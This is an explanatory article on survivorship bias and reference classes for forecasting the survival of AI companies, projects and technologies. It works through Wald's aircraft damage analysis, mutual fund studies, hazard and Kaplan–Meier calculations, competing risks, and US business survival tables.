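# Founding cohorts and survivors as base rates for forecasting AI developers and projects

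## What are founding-cohort and survivor base rates, and why do they differ?

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a group of comparable cases. Forecasters start with it before considering the particulars of the case. To forecast whether a young AI company will still exist in five years, they might begin with the share of earlier AI companies that lasted that long. That share depends on whether the sample includes every company that started in a given period or only those that still exist when the list is made. A list of existing companies is usually much easier to get.

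Suppose ten AI companies start in 2020 and each raises $10 million. By 2025 six have closed, each returning $2 million to its investors. Four still operate and are worth $30 million each. Eight of the ten trained their own large models, and three of those eight survive. The other two built products on rented models, and one of them survives.

| Question | All ten companies | The four that remain |
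|---|---|---|
| What share lasted five years? | 4 of 10 | 4 of 4, as on any list of survivors |
| What did investors have after five years, on average? | $13.2 million | $30 million |
| Did training its own models help a company last? | 3 of the 8 that did so lasted, and 1 of the 2 that did not | 3 of the 4 did so |

An analyst is more likely to miss some of the closures than to miss all of them and report "4 of 4" as the survival rate. Suppose three of the six closures happened before 2023. An analyst who starts from a 2023 directory finds seven companies, sees that four still operate in 2025, and reports a 57% survival rate. That is a correct two-year rate for companies that have already reached their third year, but it overstates the chance that a new company lasts five years because it leaves out the three early closures.

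A base rate's reference class is the group of cases it comes from. The ten companies above are a founding cohort, meaning everything of a given kind that started in a given period, including what has since ended. The four belong to the surviving population, which is everything of that kind that still exists on the date of the list. A real list from 2025 would also include companies that started in 2022 or 2024, some too young to have had much chance to fail.

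Survivorship bias is the error of ignoring that cases that ended are missing from the sample. Survivors are still the right sample for some forecasts. Failure bias is the opposite error of relying on a sample with too large a share of failures, as when someone judges the odds for AI start-ups from a handful of notorious collapses.

Companies also leave lists for reasons other than failure. Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, used trading data to estimate nine years of membership of an Indian index of smaller companies, because the stock exchange does not publish past member lists. Of the 1,437 stocks that had ever been in the index, about 16% had left the exchange altogether, 33% had shrunk out of the index, and 33% had outgrown it. Similarly, an AI start-up leaves a list of independent companies whether it goes bankrupt or a larger company buys it at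 a high price.

### The outside view

Forecasting from comparable cases is called the outside view, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) separated evidence about the single case from knowledge of how similar cases turned out, and argued that people rely on the single case even when their evidence about it is thin. This produces the "planning fallacy", in which people underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of missed deadlines. Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking "how long do such projects usually last?" before asking what might delay this one. They acknowledged that nobody had yet tested this procedure systematically, and that some questions, such as when a cure for leukemia would arrive, have few if any comparable cases. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993)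 later attributed over-optimistic forecasts to the "inside view", which treats each problem as unique.

Kahneman's first encounter with the outside view, recounted in *Beware the 'inside view'*, included both kinds of sample. In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on decision making. After about a year, the members privately estimated how much longer they needed, and their guesses centred on two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The failure rate comes from all the teams at that stage, while the seven to ten years comes only from those that succeeded. If Kahneman had asked only how long such textbooks take, the team would not have learned that about 40% of teams never finished. The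 book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast a fluke, and Fox was relying on memory rather than a systematic survey, but the story does show that an expert can know about failures and not think of them until someone asks.

### From Wald's aircraft to mutual funds

The best-known case of failures missing from the data comes from the Second World War. The mathematician Abraham Wald, who worked in a group of statisticians at Columbia University that advised the US military, wrote eight memoranda on estimating how vulnerable a plane was to enemy fire, using damage records from the planes that came back. The Center for Naval Analyses reprinted them as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980).

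One of Wald's invented examples shows the method. Of 400 planes on a mission, 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Assume that only hits bring planes down, and that a plane has the same chance q of surviving each one. The 68 planes that came back with one hit are then a fraction q of all those that took exactly one, so 68/q planes must have taken one hit. For two hits the figure is 29/q², and so on. Together these must account for the 160 planes that did not come back unscathed:

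68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so a single hit downs a plane about 15% of the time. Wald then split the plane into parts. In the example, the engines make up 27% of the exposed surface but account for only 19% of the hits on returning planes, while the fuselage has 35% of the surface and 39% of the hits. If enemy fire lands in proportion to surface area, many of the planes hit in the engines must not have returned. An engine hit has a calculated 39% chance of downing a plane, compared with 5% for a fuselage hit.

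Wald could do this because he knew how many planes had set out and made an assumption about where the bullets landed. He stated that this assumption could not be derived from the damage on returning planes. If every returning plane has its hits in one area, either the enemy never hits the rest of the plane or every hit there is fatal, and the returning planes look the same in both cases. Similarly, an analyst who finds no surviving AI company of a certain type can't tell from the survivors alone whether nobody started one or they all closed.

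In popular versions of the story, Wald confronts officers who wanted to armour the parts with the most bullet holes. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the dramatic parts and wrote that Wald's memoranda contain no advice on what the military should do. That goes slightly too far, since Wald does remark that such results could guide where to place armour. In a postscript, Casselman cites a later note in which W. Allen Wallis, a member of the wartime group, confirmed that the military had been inclined to protect the parts where returning planes showed the most hits.

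Economists measured the same problem in mutual funds in the 1990s. Fund companies tend to close weak funds or merge them into others, so a database that covers only current funds omits the weak funds' entire history. Swedroe's *How Survivorship Biases Happen* cites a study by Lipper, a fund-data company. The 568 stock funds that existed in 1986 returned 13.4% that year. By 1996, 24% of them had vanished, and recalculating the 1986 return without them raised it to 14.7%. If every fund counts equally, the vanished funds must have returned about 9.3% in 1986.

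Elton, Gruber and Blake (1995), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided survivorship bias by tracking every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the merger terms to work out what its investors received. They put the bias at about 0.9 percentage points a year and restated that figure in *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (2001). After adjustment for risk, surviving funds trailed the market by 0.13% a year and the funds that ended trailed it by 2.88%. The average fund trails the market by only about 0.7 points, so a bias of 0.9 points can turn a below-market record into an above-market one. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, cites two other estimates of the bias, 0.8 and 1.4 points.

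Even these samples had gaps. The funds on the 1976 list had already survived until 1976, so they were not strictly a founding cohort. *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, a 2002 article by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues with the same title as Carhart's earlier paper, uses this to explain why only 2.3% of those funds disappeared each year, against 3.6% in the article's own broader data. Elton and colleagues found that a database sold as "survivor bias free" had no monthly returns for 51 small funds, 50 of which had merged or closed. The database listed these failures, but anyone who calculated monthly performance from it would have left them out.

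### Three errors that people confuse

People use "survivorship bias" for at least three mistakes, which arise under different conditions.

Leaving out companies that closed is enough to make a survival rate wrong. Even if all six closures in the ten-company example were due to bad luck rather than the quality of the companies, an analyst who left them out would still overstate the chance of lasting five years.

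Survivors give a wrong average outcome only if the missing cases did better or worse than the rest. If closures were random, the four survivors would on average resemble the original ten, and their revenue or growth would fairly represent the whole cohort. In practice, closures are rarely random. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 23% of the worst-performing quarter of US stock funds merged or closed within the following five years, compared with 10% of the best-performing quarter. The bias also grows with the length of the sample. Carhart and colleagues measured it at 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples and about 1 point a year in samples longer than 15 years, which is consistent with funds closing after several bad years rather than just one.

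Wrong lessons about what causes success are harder to spot, because they can appear even when the analyst isn't studying survival. Suppose a cautious strategy always earns 10, while a bold one earns 20 half the time and nothing the other half, and companies that earn nothing close. Among survivors, the bold strategy earns twice as much as the cautious one, even though both average 10 across all companies. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) describes the organisational researcher Jerker Denrell's work on this "undersampling of failure". On this account, ambitious managers who copy the people at the top may be copying risks that kept others from getting there. Denrell thinks missing data is the lesser problem, since statistics could correct for it. He thinks the greater problem is that people misjudge failures even when they know as much about them as about successes.

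An analyst who knows that failures are missing from a sample can tell that its survival rate is too high, but not which way a conclusion about causes will be off. Elton and colleagues warn that a survivors-only sample can make good performance look more persistent than it is. Carhart and colleagues found the reverse in their fund data, where leaving out the funds that ended made performance look less persistent. A fund that does badly at first stays in such a sample only if it recovers, so early losers seem to recover more often than they do.

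Correcting for missing failures can also overshoot. *Reverse Survivorship Bias (Digest Summary)* (Larocco, 2013) summarises research which argues that the usual correction makes mutual funds look worse than they are. A fund often closes after a run of bad luck, before its luck can even out. Its record therefore understates its managers' skill, and adding that record back pulls the average down too far. Unlike failure bias, this can happen even when the sample contains the right number of failures, so that the survival rate is correct but the estimate of quality is too low. Similarly, an AI company that runs out of money when funding is scarce belongs in the count of closures, but its last accounts may be a poor measure of what its product was worth.

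### Developers, projects and technologies

The choice of sample matters to three kinds of AI forecast. The first is whether a developer will last, which concerns companies. A company's lifespan may be measured from founding or from first funding, and the possible endings include closure, purchase and the hire-and-license deal, in which a larger company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. The second is whether a project will reach use, which concerns efforts inside organisations, such as a hospital's trial of a diagnostic tool. A sample of tools in daily use leaves out every trial that went no further. The third is whether a technology will spread, which concerns whole techniques or products, and the comparable cases include inventions that few people now remember.

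A base rate for one of these is a poor substitute for another. A technology can spread through an economy even if most of the companies that first sold it close, and a hospital's diagnostic tool can stay in use for years after its developer has sold the business. A 60% closure rate among AI start-ups, as in the ten-company example, could occur whether or not the technology they sell spreads.

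## How large is the distortion, and how is it calculated?

The gap between the survival rates of a founding cohort and a list of survivors depends mainly on how many cases ended before the list begins. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, has methods for calculating this gap.

### Survival, hazard and conditional survival

The survival function, S(t), is the share of a founding cohort that still exists t years after the clock starts. If 40 of 100 companies are still operating five years after founding, S(5) is 0.40. The hazard is the chance that something still existing at a given age ends in the next period, here a year. With yearly hazards h₁, h₂ and so on, the share that reaches year t is

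S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

Conditional survival is the chance of lasting a further s years, given survival to age t:

S(t + s) / S(t)

Suppose companies have a 20% chance of closing in each of their first three years and an 8% chance in each year after that. Then 0.8³, or 51%, survive the first three years, and 0.8³ × 0.92⁷, or 29%, reach year ten. Of the companies still operating at year three, 0.92⁷, or 56%, reach year ten. The base rate for reaching year ten is therefore 29% for a new company and 56% for a three-year-old one. A forecaster who swaps these rates will nearly double the estimate for the new company or nearly halve the estimate for the older one.

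In general, a list that begins with companies of age a overstates a new company's chance of reaching any later age by a factor of 1/S(a), which is 1/0.512, or 1.95, in the example. The factor depends only on the losses before the list begins, not on the length of the forecast. If a tenth of companies close before they can appear on the list, the overstatement is about 11%. If three-quarters do, survival looks four times as likely as it is. In the example, the list distorts the typical lifetime even more. Half of all the companies close within about 3.3 years, but half of those alive at year three survive past year 11.

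Researchers often use a continuous version of the hazard, λ(t) = −d ln S(t)/dt, which is a rate rather than a probability. A 20% chance of closing within a year corresponds to a rate of about 0.22 per year, and for small hazards the two numbers are almost the same. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) estimated this rate for more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. The rate stayed roughly constant with age, and about half of the companies disappeared within ten years. If the hazard is constant, a company that has been listed for 20 years has the same chance of lasting five more as one that listed last week. But the study measures age from when a company enters a database of listed firms, and most start-ups that fail are never listed. Its result is therefore compatible with a high early hazard among new companies.

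### Hazards can fall even if no company improves

In the example above, the hazard fell from 20% to 8%. A fall like this can occur even when no company changes, so it doesn't by itself show that companies get better at surviving as they gain experience.

In a hypothetical cohort, half the companies are fragile, with a constant 40% chance of closing each year, and half are sturdy, with a constant 5% chance.

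| Age of the cohort | Share of the original cohort still alive | Share of survivors that are sturdy | Share of survivors that close in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 78% | 61% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 63% | 71% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 54% | 80% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 43% | 91% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 30% | 99% | 5.4% |

By year five, the fragile companies have shrunk to 3.9% of the original cohort (0.5 × 0.6⁵), while the sturdy ones make up 38.7% (0.5 × 0.95⁵). About 91% of survivors are then sturdy, so the cohort's hazard over the following year is about 8% (0.09 × 40% + 0.91 × 5%). The hazard has fallen by almost two-thirds because most of the fragile companies are gone.

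Vaupel and Yashin (1985) show in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* that a cohort's hazard is the average of its groups' hazards, weighted by each group's share of the survivors. In one of their examples, the rate at which released prisoners reoffend falls with time since release. This could happen even if each former prisoner's risk is constant, because those most likely to reoffend do so early. Another example combines a group whose hazard is high and constant with a group whose hazard starts low and climbs. The combined hazard first falls and then rises, so an analyst who watches for only a short time sees a steady decline even though nobody's risk is falling. This is a reason for caution with AI companies, most of which have a short history.

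The forecast hazard for a five-year-old company of unknown type is 8% for the next year, whatever caused the decline. But Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *How to interpret hazard ratios*, warn against reading such a figure as the risk that each member of the group faces. They use a nearly identical example, a half-and-half mix of patients with constant death rates of 0.5 and 0.1, in which the overall rate starts at 0.3 and falls towards 0.1. In the company example, no individual company has an 8% hazard. A fragile company that a patient investor has kept open for five years still has a 40% chance of closing in the sixth. Sorting also continues after year five, so projecting the 8.2% forward would give a figure of 65% for the five-year-olds that reach year ten, when the actual figure is 71%.

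Evidence from real industries supports both explanations. Thompson (2005), in *Selection and Firm Survival*, examined 90 years of American iron and steel shipbuilding. Older and larger shipbuilders were more likely to survive, as in most industries, but the pattern disappeared once Thompson controlled for firms' experience before entry, a proxy for their quality. Sorting therefore seems to have produced most of the apparent benefit of age. However, *Models of firm dynamics and the hazard rate of exits* (2024) found evidence that listed British firms actively learn, even after allowing for unobserved differences between them. A forecaster can use the lower hazard of older companies without settling this dispute, but should not assume that a weak company becomes safe by surviving for five years.

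### Long-lived companies are over-represented among the living

Conditional survival is enough when everything on a list is the same age. A directory of AI companies mixes ages, which introduces another distortion. A company that lasts 12 years appears in 12 annual editions, while one that lasts two years appears in two, so any single edition overrepresents long-lived companies. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling.

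To calculate the distortion, suppose r companies start each year at a steady pace. Let X be a company's full lifetime, with average E[X], and let f(x) be the share of all companies founded whose lifetime is x.

1. A company with lifetime x is alive today only if it started within the last x years.
2. The living population therefore contains r × x × f(x) companies with lifetime x.
3. Adding these up over all lifetimes gives a total of r × E[X] living companies.
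4. Dividing step 2 by step 3, the share of living companies with lifetime x is x × f(x) / E[X].
5. The average lifetime of the living companies is the sum of x times that share, which is E[X²] / E[X].

The result also equals E[X] + Var(X)/E[X], where Var(X) is the variance of lifetimes. If every company lasted equally long, the variance would be zero and there would be no distortion. The more lifetimes vary, the larger the distortion. With a constant hazard, the average lifetime of companies alive at a given time is exactly twice that of the founding cohort.

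Suppose 100 companies start every year, of which 80 last two years and 20 last 12 years. The average lifetime of the companies founded is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 years. On any given day, 80 × 2 = 160 short-lived companies and 20 × 12 = 240 long-lived ones are alive. Long-lived companies are therefore 20% of those founded but 60% of those alive, and the average lifetime of those alive is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 12 = 8 years. The formula gives the same result, since E[X²] = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 144 = 32 and E[X²]/E[X] = 32/4 = 8.

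A directory shows only how old its companies are so far, since they haven't ended yet. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based methods for length-biased survival data*, set out the relevant result for patients who are already ill when they join a study. With steady entry, the time already elapsed and the time remaining follow the same distribution. The companies in the example have therefore existed for four years on average and will last another four on average.

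Estimates of how long people live with dementia had mostly come from following people who already had it, which leaves out those who died quickly. *A Reevaluation of the Duration of Survival after the Onset of Dementia* (Wolfson et al., 2001) corrected for this length bias in data on 821 elderly Canadians with dementia. The correction halved the estimated median survival after the first symptoms, from 6.6 years to 3.3.

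The correction, which halves estimated median survival from 6.6 to 3.3 years, can be checked against a study that followed people from the start. NEJM Clinician summarises a study of 13,004 older people in England and Wales, 438 of whom developed dementia during 14 years of follow-up. Their median survival was 4.5 years, which is well below the uncorrected estimate and so supports the direction of the correction, but is above the corrected one. The two studies covered different populations and may have dated onset differently, so the gap does not show that the correction went too far. *Is Dementia More Fatal Than Previously Estimated?* avoids the difference in populations by comparing new and existing cases within a single population. Over two years, the increase in mortality associated with dementia was about three times as high among the new cases, even though their dementia was milder.

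### Rapidly rising entry can reverse the error

The derivation assumed that the same number of companies start every year. In AI, the number has grown quickly, and that changes the result.

If the number of new companies doubles every year in the earlier example, where companies last either two years or 12, most living companies are very young and the long-lived ones have had little time to accumulate. The long-lived companies make up 25% of the list rather than 60%, close to their 20% share of all companies founded. The average full lifetime on the list falls from 8 years to 4.5, so most of the length bias is gone. However, ages become badly misleading, because the average company on the list is just under one year old, while the average company founded lasts four years. An analyst who used the average age to estimate how long companies last would be far too pessimistic.

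Using recently closed companies skews the estimate in the same direction. Almost every company that closes this year lasted two years, because the companies now closing after 12 years were founded when hardly any were starting. The average lifetime of recently closed companies is therefore about two years, half the true figure.

An industry's yearly closure rate also depends on how fast the number of new companies grows. If 100 companies start every year, in the same mix of fragile and sturdy as before, the industry eventually settles at 125 fragile and 1,000 sturdy companies, counted just after each year's new companies join. In the following year, 100 of these 1,125 companies close, a rate of 8.9%. If the number of new companies doubles every year instead, with no change in the companies themselves, 43% of companies are fragile and 20% of all companies close each year.

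| | Steady entry | Entry doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of living companies that are fragile | 11% | 43% |
| Share of living companies that close each year | 8.9% | 20% |
| Ten-year survival if that rate applied every year | 39% | 11% |
| True ten-year survival of a founding cohort | 30% | 30% |

The usual error is to apply the mature industry's closure rate to a new company, which is too optimistic, but using the booming industry's rate is too pessimistic. A high closure rate among AI companies would therefore not by itself show that they are weaker than companies in older industries. The forecaster has to compare companies of the same age to find out.

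### Estimating survival from incomplete records

Real records are incomplete at both ends. Some cases have not ended when observation stops, so their full lifetimes are unknown (right censoring). Others enter the data only after surviving for some time (late entry, or left truncation).

Leaving out companies that still exist makes lifetimes look too short, because long-lived companies are the most likely to still exist. When Daepp and colleagues used only companies that had both appeared and disappeared within the study period, they found a half-life of about seven years. Including the rest raised it to about ten. Ignoring late entry makes lifetimes look too long, because it counts years of survival during which the data could not have recorded a company's closure.

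The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard way to calculate a survival curve from incomplete records, can deal with both problems. Here are eight invented AI companies. The first four are in the database from their founding. The other four joined later, for instance because the compilers only noticed them once they had a product.

| Company | Age when it enters the data | Age when last seen | Status when last seen |
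|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | Closed |
| B | 0 | 3 | Closed |
| C | 0 | 2.5 | Operating |
| D | 0 | 4.5 | Operating |
| E | 1.5 | 4 | Closed |
| F | 1.5 | 6 | Operating |
| G | 2.5 | 7 | Operating |
| H | 3.5 | 5 | Closed |

At each age when one or more companies close, n is the number of companies under observation, meaning those that had already entered the data and had not yet closed or dropped out of view. If d of them close at that age, the share that continues is 1 − d/n. The survival curve at any age is the product of these shares up to that age.

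At age one, only A, B, C and D are under observation. A closes, so three-quarters continue. At age three, B, D, E, F and G are under observation. C is no longer observed, and H has not yet entered. B closes, so four-fifths continue, and estimated survival is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%.

| Age | Companies under observation | Estimated survival | Count if late entry is ignored | Survival if late entry is ignored |
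|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 75% | 8 | 88% |
| 3 | 5 | 60% | 6 | 73% |
| 4 | 5 | 48% | 5 | 58% |
| 5 | 3 | 32% | 3 | 39% |

The last two columns treat all eight companies as though someone had watched them from founding. At age one, this counts E, F, G and H as survivors, even though the data could not have recorded them failing at that age. The counts are the same from age four onwards, but the early error carries through to every later figure. Other shortcuts produce larger errors. Dropping the four companies that still operate leaves only companies that closed by age five, which implies that none survive beyond it. Treating those four as if they had closed when last seen gives a 25% survival rate, since only F and G of the eight got past age five.

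Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, tested the adjustment for late entry on simulated lifetimes with a true median of 25. When about 42% of cases ended before they could enter the data, ignoring late entry gave a median of 31.25, while adjusting for it gave 24.44. They also applied the adjustment to French patients with an immune deficiency, who enter a national registry only after diagnosis. Ignoring late entry gave an estimate that 30% of patients die before age 75, and adjusting for it lowered that age to 62.

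The method has two limits that matter for young industries. When few companies are under observation at an early age, a single closure can greatly lower every later estimate, as A's closure does in the example, by a quarter. If no company had entered the data before the age of 18 months, the calculation could begin only at 18 months. It would then estimate survival only for companies that reached that age, and the data would not show how many had closed earlier.

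The adjustment also assumes that companies entering late are typical of companies of the same age. Some medical studies admit patients only after a milestone. *Penalized regression for left-truncated and right-censored survival data* gives the example of a genomic test, which patients who die soon after diagnosis never reach. Many start-up databases similarly add companies only after their first funding. This is a bigger problem, because funding itself helps a company survive. Funded companies that enter at age two probably have better prospects than unfunded two-year-olds outside the data, so the survival estimate will be too high for founders as a whole. In the simulations in *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation*, the adjustment worked when known characteristics explained the link between entry time and survival and the analysis accounted for them.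 An analyst who knows which companies had funding, and when, can account for funding in a similar way. Estimates of investors' returns have a related problem, because a start-up's value is usually visible only when it raises money or changes hands. The economist John Cochrane devised a correction for this.

Different generations can be hard to compare. In *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems*, for example, Gomez Tejeiro, Chataing and colleagues (2026) followed 163 communities of open-source developers working on security tools. By the end of 2021, 55 had become largely inactive. The other 108 had not, so their lifespans were right-censored. The researchers calculated a yearly hazard by dividing the number of communities that became inactive by the total years at risk. It was about ten times as high for communities that began in 2018 as for those that began before 2010.

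Part of that gap may come from the data. The researchers started from a list of tools as it stood in 2022, and a project that began in 2005 and died in 2007 was probably less likely to be on it than one that began in 2018 and stalled in 2020. The older communities' rates also include many later years with few failures, while the 2018 group's rate covers only its first few years. In the cohort of fragile and sturdy companies, the same calculation gives a hazard of 19% after three years of observation and 12% after twelve. A difference in age alone would therefore produce a noticeable gap between otherwise identical generations, but one much smaller than tenfold.

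### Closures and purchases compete

So far, every company has been counted as either closed or continuing. In practice, a company may also be bought by a larger one or merge with another. These are competing outcomes, because a company absorbed by a buyer can no longer go bankrupt on its own.

Analysts often treat purchases as right-censored cases, as if the companies had dropped out of view. This is a mistake when forecasting how many companies will close. The Kaplan–Meier method treats censored companies as still facing the same risk of closure as the companies that remain, but a purchased company no longer faces that risk.

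In a hypothetical cohort of 1,000 start-ups, 10% of those still independent close each year and other companies buy 15%. In the first year, 100 close, 150 are bought and 750 stay independent. In the second year, 75 close, because only 750 were still independent. After five years, 305 have closed, 458 have been bought and 237 are still independent.

| Outcome after five years | Counting outcomes together | Treating the other outcome as censoring |
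|---|---|---|
| Closed | 31% | 41% |
| Purchased | 46% | 56% |
| Still independent | 24% | 24% |
| Total | 100%, apart from rounding | About 120% |

The figures in the right-hand column come from applying one hazard at a time, 1 − 0.9⁵ for closures and 1 − 0.85⁵ for purchases. They add up to more than the whole cohort because the calculation includes closures of companies that have already been bought.

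The correct figure for each outcome is its cumulative incidence. At each age, the analyst multiplies the share of companies still independent just before that age by the fraction of them that then have that outcome, and adds the results over time. In the eight-company example, suppose that E was bought at age four instead of closing. Closures then contribute 1 × 1/4 at age one, 0.75 × 1/5 at age three and 0.48 × 1/3 at age five, for a total of 56%. The purchase contributes 0.6 × 1/5, or 12%, and the remaining 32% are still independent. Treating E as censored would have given 60% for closures. *Regression models for censored time-to-event data using infinitesimal jack-knife pseudo-observations* explains that the method handles late entry as before, by counting only the companies under observation at each age.

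The error can be large. Alligon and colleagues cite an analysis of patients who had received stem-cell transplants, some of whom died without their disease returning. The estimated five-year risk of relapse was 51.5% when those deaths were treated as censoring and 31.6% when they were counted as a competing outcome.

The larger figure estimates how many companies would close if nobody could buy them, which a forecaster might want to know if regulators were about to block such purchases. But the estimate holds only if the purchased companies would otherwise have closed at the same rate as the rest. The lifetimes alone can't show whether buyers mostly rescue struggling companies, which would make the estimate too low, or mostly pick the strongest, which would make it too high.

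Competing outcomes also affect one another's totals. A low closure rate may mean that companies are healthy, or only that many are acquired before they can close, so Alligon and colleagues advise reporting every outcome together. Competing outcomes can also have different causes. *Optimal Embeddedness and Governance in Biotech Venture Capital Syndicates* (Hu and Oraiopoulos, 2025) modelled stock-market listings and acquisitions as competing outcomes for 11,680 biotechnology start-ups. The two had different relationships with how often a start-up's investors had worked together before, which a single "exit" rate would have hidden.

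The half-life of about ten years that Daepp and colleagues found for listed companies includes every way of leaving the database. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of the departures, while bankruptcy and liquidation together account for only 8%. A forecaster who read the half-life as the time it takes for half of companies to fail would therefore greatly overstate failure. The definition of an ending needs even more care for AI developers, because a company can still legally exist after its leaders have left in a hire-and-license deal. The analyst has to decide before counting whether such a deal is a closure, a purchase or a separate outcome.

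## What do company and venture data show when failures are counted?

About half of the business locations that open with employees in the United States last five years, and about a third last ten. These widely quoted rates come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which follows each year's openings until they close. They are founding-cohort rates, unlike figures from a directory of existing businesses. But they leave out many early failures, because the Bureau counts a business only once it has employees.

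### The official survival tables

The newest tables run to March 2026. WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026) reports that 75,380 private business locations opened in Florida in the year to March 2021, and that 34,036 of them were still operating five years later. The table compares the Florida locations with the national cohort of 2013.

| Years since opening | Florida, 2021 cohort | US, 2013 cohort | US information sector, 2013 cohort |
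|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.6% | 79.6% | 74.9% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 68.9% | 63.5% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 50.4% | 55.3% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 50.6% | 44.3% |
| 10 | Not yet known | 34.7% | 29.1% |

In Florida, 49.4% of the 2020 cohort lasted five years, and the 2021 cohort did worse. But one state is a poor guide to the country. Axios (2025) gives a national five-year survival rate of 51.6% for locations that opened in the year to March 2019, ranging from 41.1% in Washington to 57.6% in West Virginia. A single year can also be unrepresentative. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports that businesses that started in 2018–19 had the highest five-year survival rate on record, possibly because of emergency loans, government stimulus and low borrowing costs during the pandemic.

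The risk of closing falls as a location ages. In the national 2013 cohort, 20% of locations closed in the first year, while 8.5% of those still open at year four closed in the fifth. A location that had lasted five years had a 69% chance of reaching year ten, twice the 35% chance of a new one. The information sector, which includes software publishers, had a lower survival rate than average, mostly because more of its locations closed in the first five years. Only 44% reached year five, compared with 51% across all industries. Of those, 66% reached year ten, compared with 69% for all industries.

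Economic conditions when a business opens also matter. *Establishment Turnover in Utah* (Jeanfreau, 2025) compared businesses that opened in 2008, at the onset of the Great Recession, with those that opened in two better years.

| Utah cohort | Open after three years | Open after five years | Share of three-year survivors that reached year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 61.3% | 49.2% | 80% |
| 2008 | 50.1% | 42.4% | 85% |
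| 2017 | 65.8% | 51.0% | 78% |

Jeanfreau emphasises that the 2008 businesses were still behind after five years. However, the gap had narrowed, because those that survived the first three years then did better than survivors in the other cohorts. The recession may have removed the most fragile businesses early, or conditions may have improved by 2011. Survival rates alone can't separate these explanations, but they show that a rate from a boom may not hold for companies that start in a downturn.

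The tables count establishments, usually single places of business, rather than companies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a chain store's new branch, which counts as an opening even though the company already existed. Similarly, an AI company that closes one of its offices adds a closure to the tables even though it stays in business. An establishment's age runs from the first quarter in which it reports any employees.

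The data also omit some businesses that hired people. Jeanfreau notes that only businesses that survive to their first March are included, so a company that hires in May and closes in December never appears. If openings occur evenly through the year, and new businesses close at the same rate before their first March as in the year after it, roughly 10% would close before being counted. The share of the 2013 cohort still open in March 2018 would then be about 45% rather than 50.6%.

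The surviving population looks very different from any of these cohorts. *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (Grimoldby, 2026) reports that 14% of US private establishments in March 2025 dated from before March 1993, and that they employed 38% of private-sector workers. Establishments less than a year old were 11% of the total and employed 3% of workers. The older ones were therefore about ten times as large on average, so the businesses people know from working in them tend to be unusually long-lived.

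Growth among survivors can also hide a shrinking cohort. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* reports that the locations still operating averaged 9.1 employees in 1995 and 22.7 in 2017. But only 102,360 of the original 569,419 locations remained by 2017, and the cohort's total employment had fallen by 44%.

### Businesses that end before they hire anyone

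Most American businesses start without employees. Official cohorts miss those that close before hiring anyone and record the rest late. Fairlie, Kroff and colleagues (2022) built a cohort that includes all of these businesses in *The Promise and Peril of Entrepreneurship*.

The US Census Bureau keeps separate records of businesses with and without employees. Businesses file income and payroll taxes separately and may use different identification numbers for each, so a business that hires its first worker can look like a new one. Researchers linked the two sets of records using employer identification numbers, a code that replaces the owner's Social Security number, and names and addresses. They counted a business as new only if it appeared in neither set in any earlier year. If another company bought or merged with a business, they treated the result as a continuation rather than a new start.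 They counted an average of 4.1 million start-ups a year from 1995 to 2011 and followed each cohort for seven years.

Only 33% of these start-ups lasted five years. However, 89% had no employees in their first year, and many were consultants, contractors or people earning some money from a hobby. Fairlie and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation without sole proprietors who had no employer identification number. Of the remaining start-ups, 45% lasted five years, a figure the researchers regard as an upper bound.

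They also compared their results with other sources, including Census Bureau data on firms with employees, which count companies rather than establishments. Another source was the Kauffman Firm Survey, which followed about 5,000 firms that started in 2004 and over-represents firms with employees.

| Cohort | Lasted one year | Lasted two years | Lasted five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US start-ups | 59% | 47% | 33% |
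| Start-ups other than sole proprietors without an employer number | 76% | 64% | 45% |
| Firms, counted from first employee (Census Bureau) | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Establishments, counted from first employee (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2013 cohort) | 80% | 69% | 51% |
| Kauffman Firm Survey | 90% | Not given | 55% |

An AI developer that plans to raise money will usually set up a company first, so 45% is a better starting point than 33%. The choice matters much less for a company that has lasted a year, because 56% of such start-ups in the full cohort and 59% in the narrower one reached year five.

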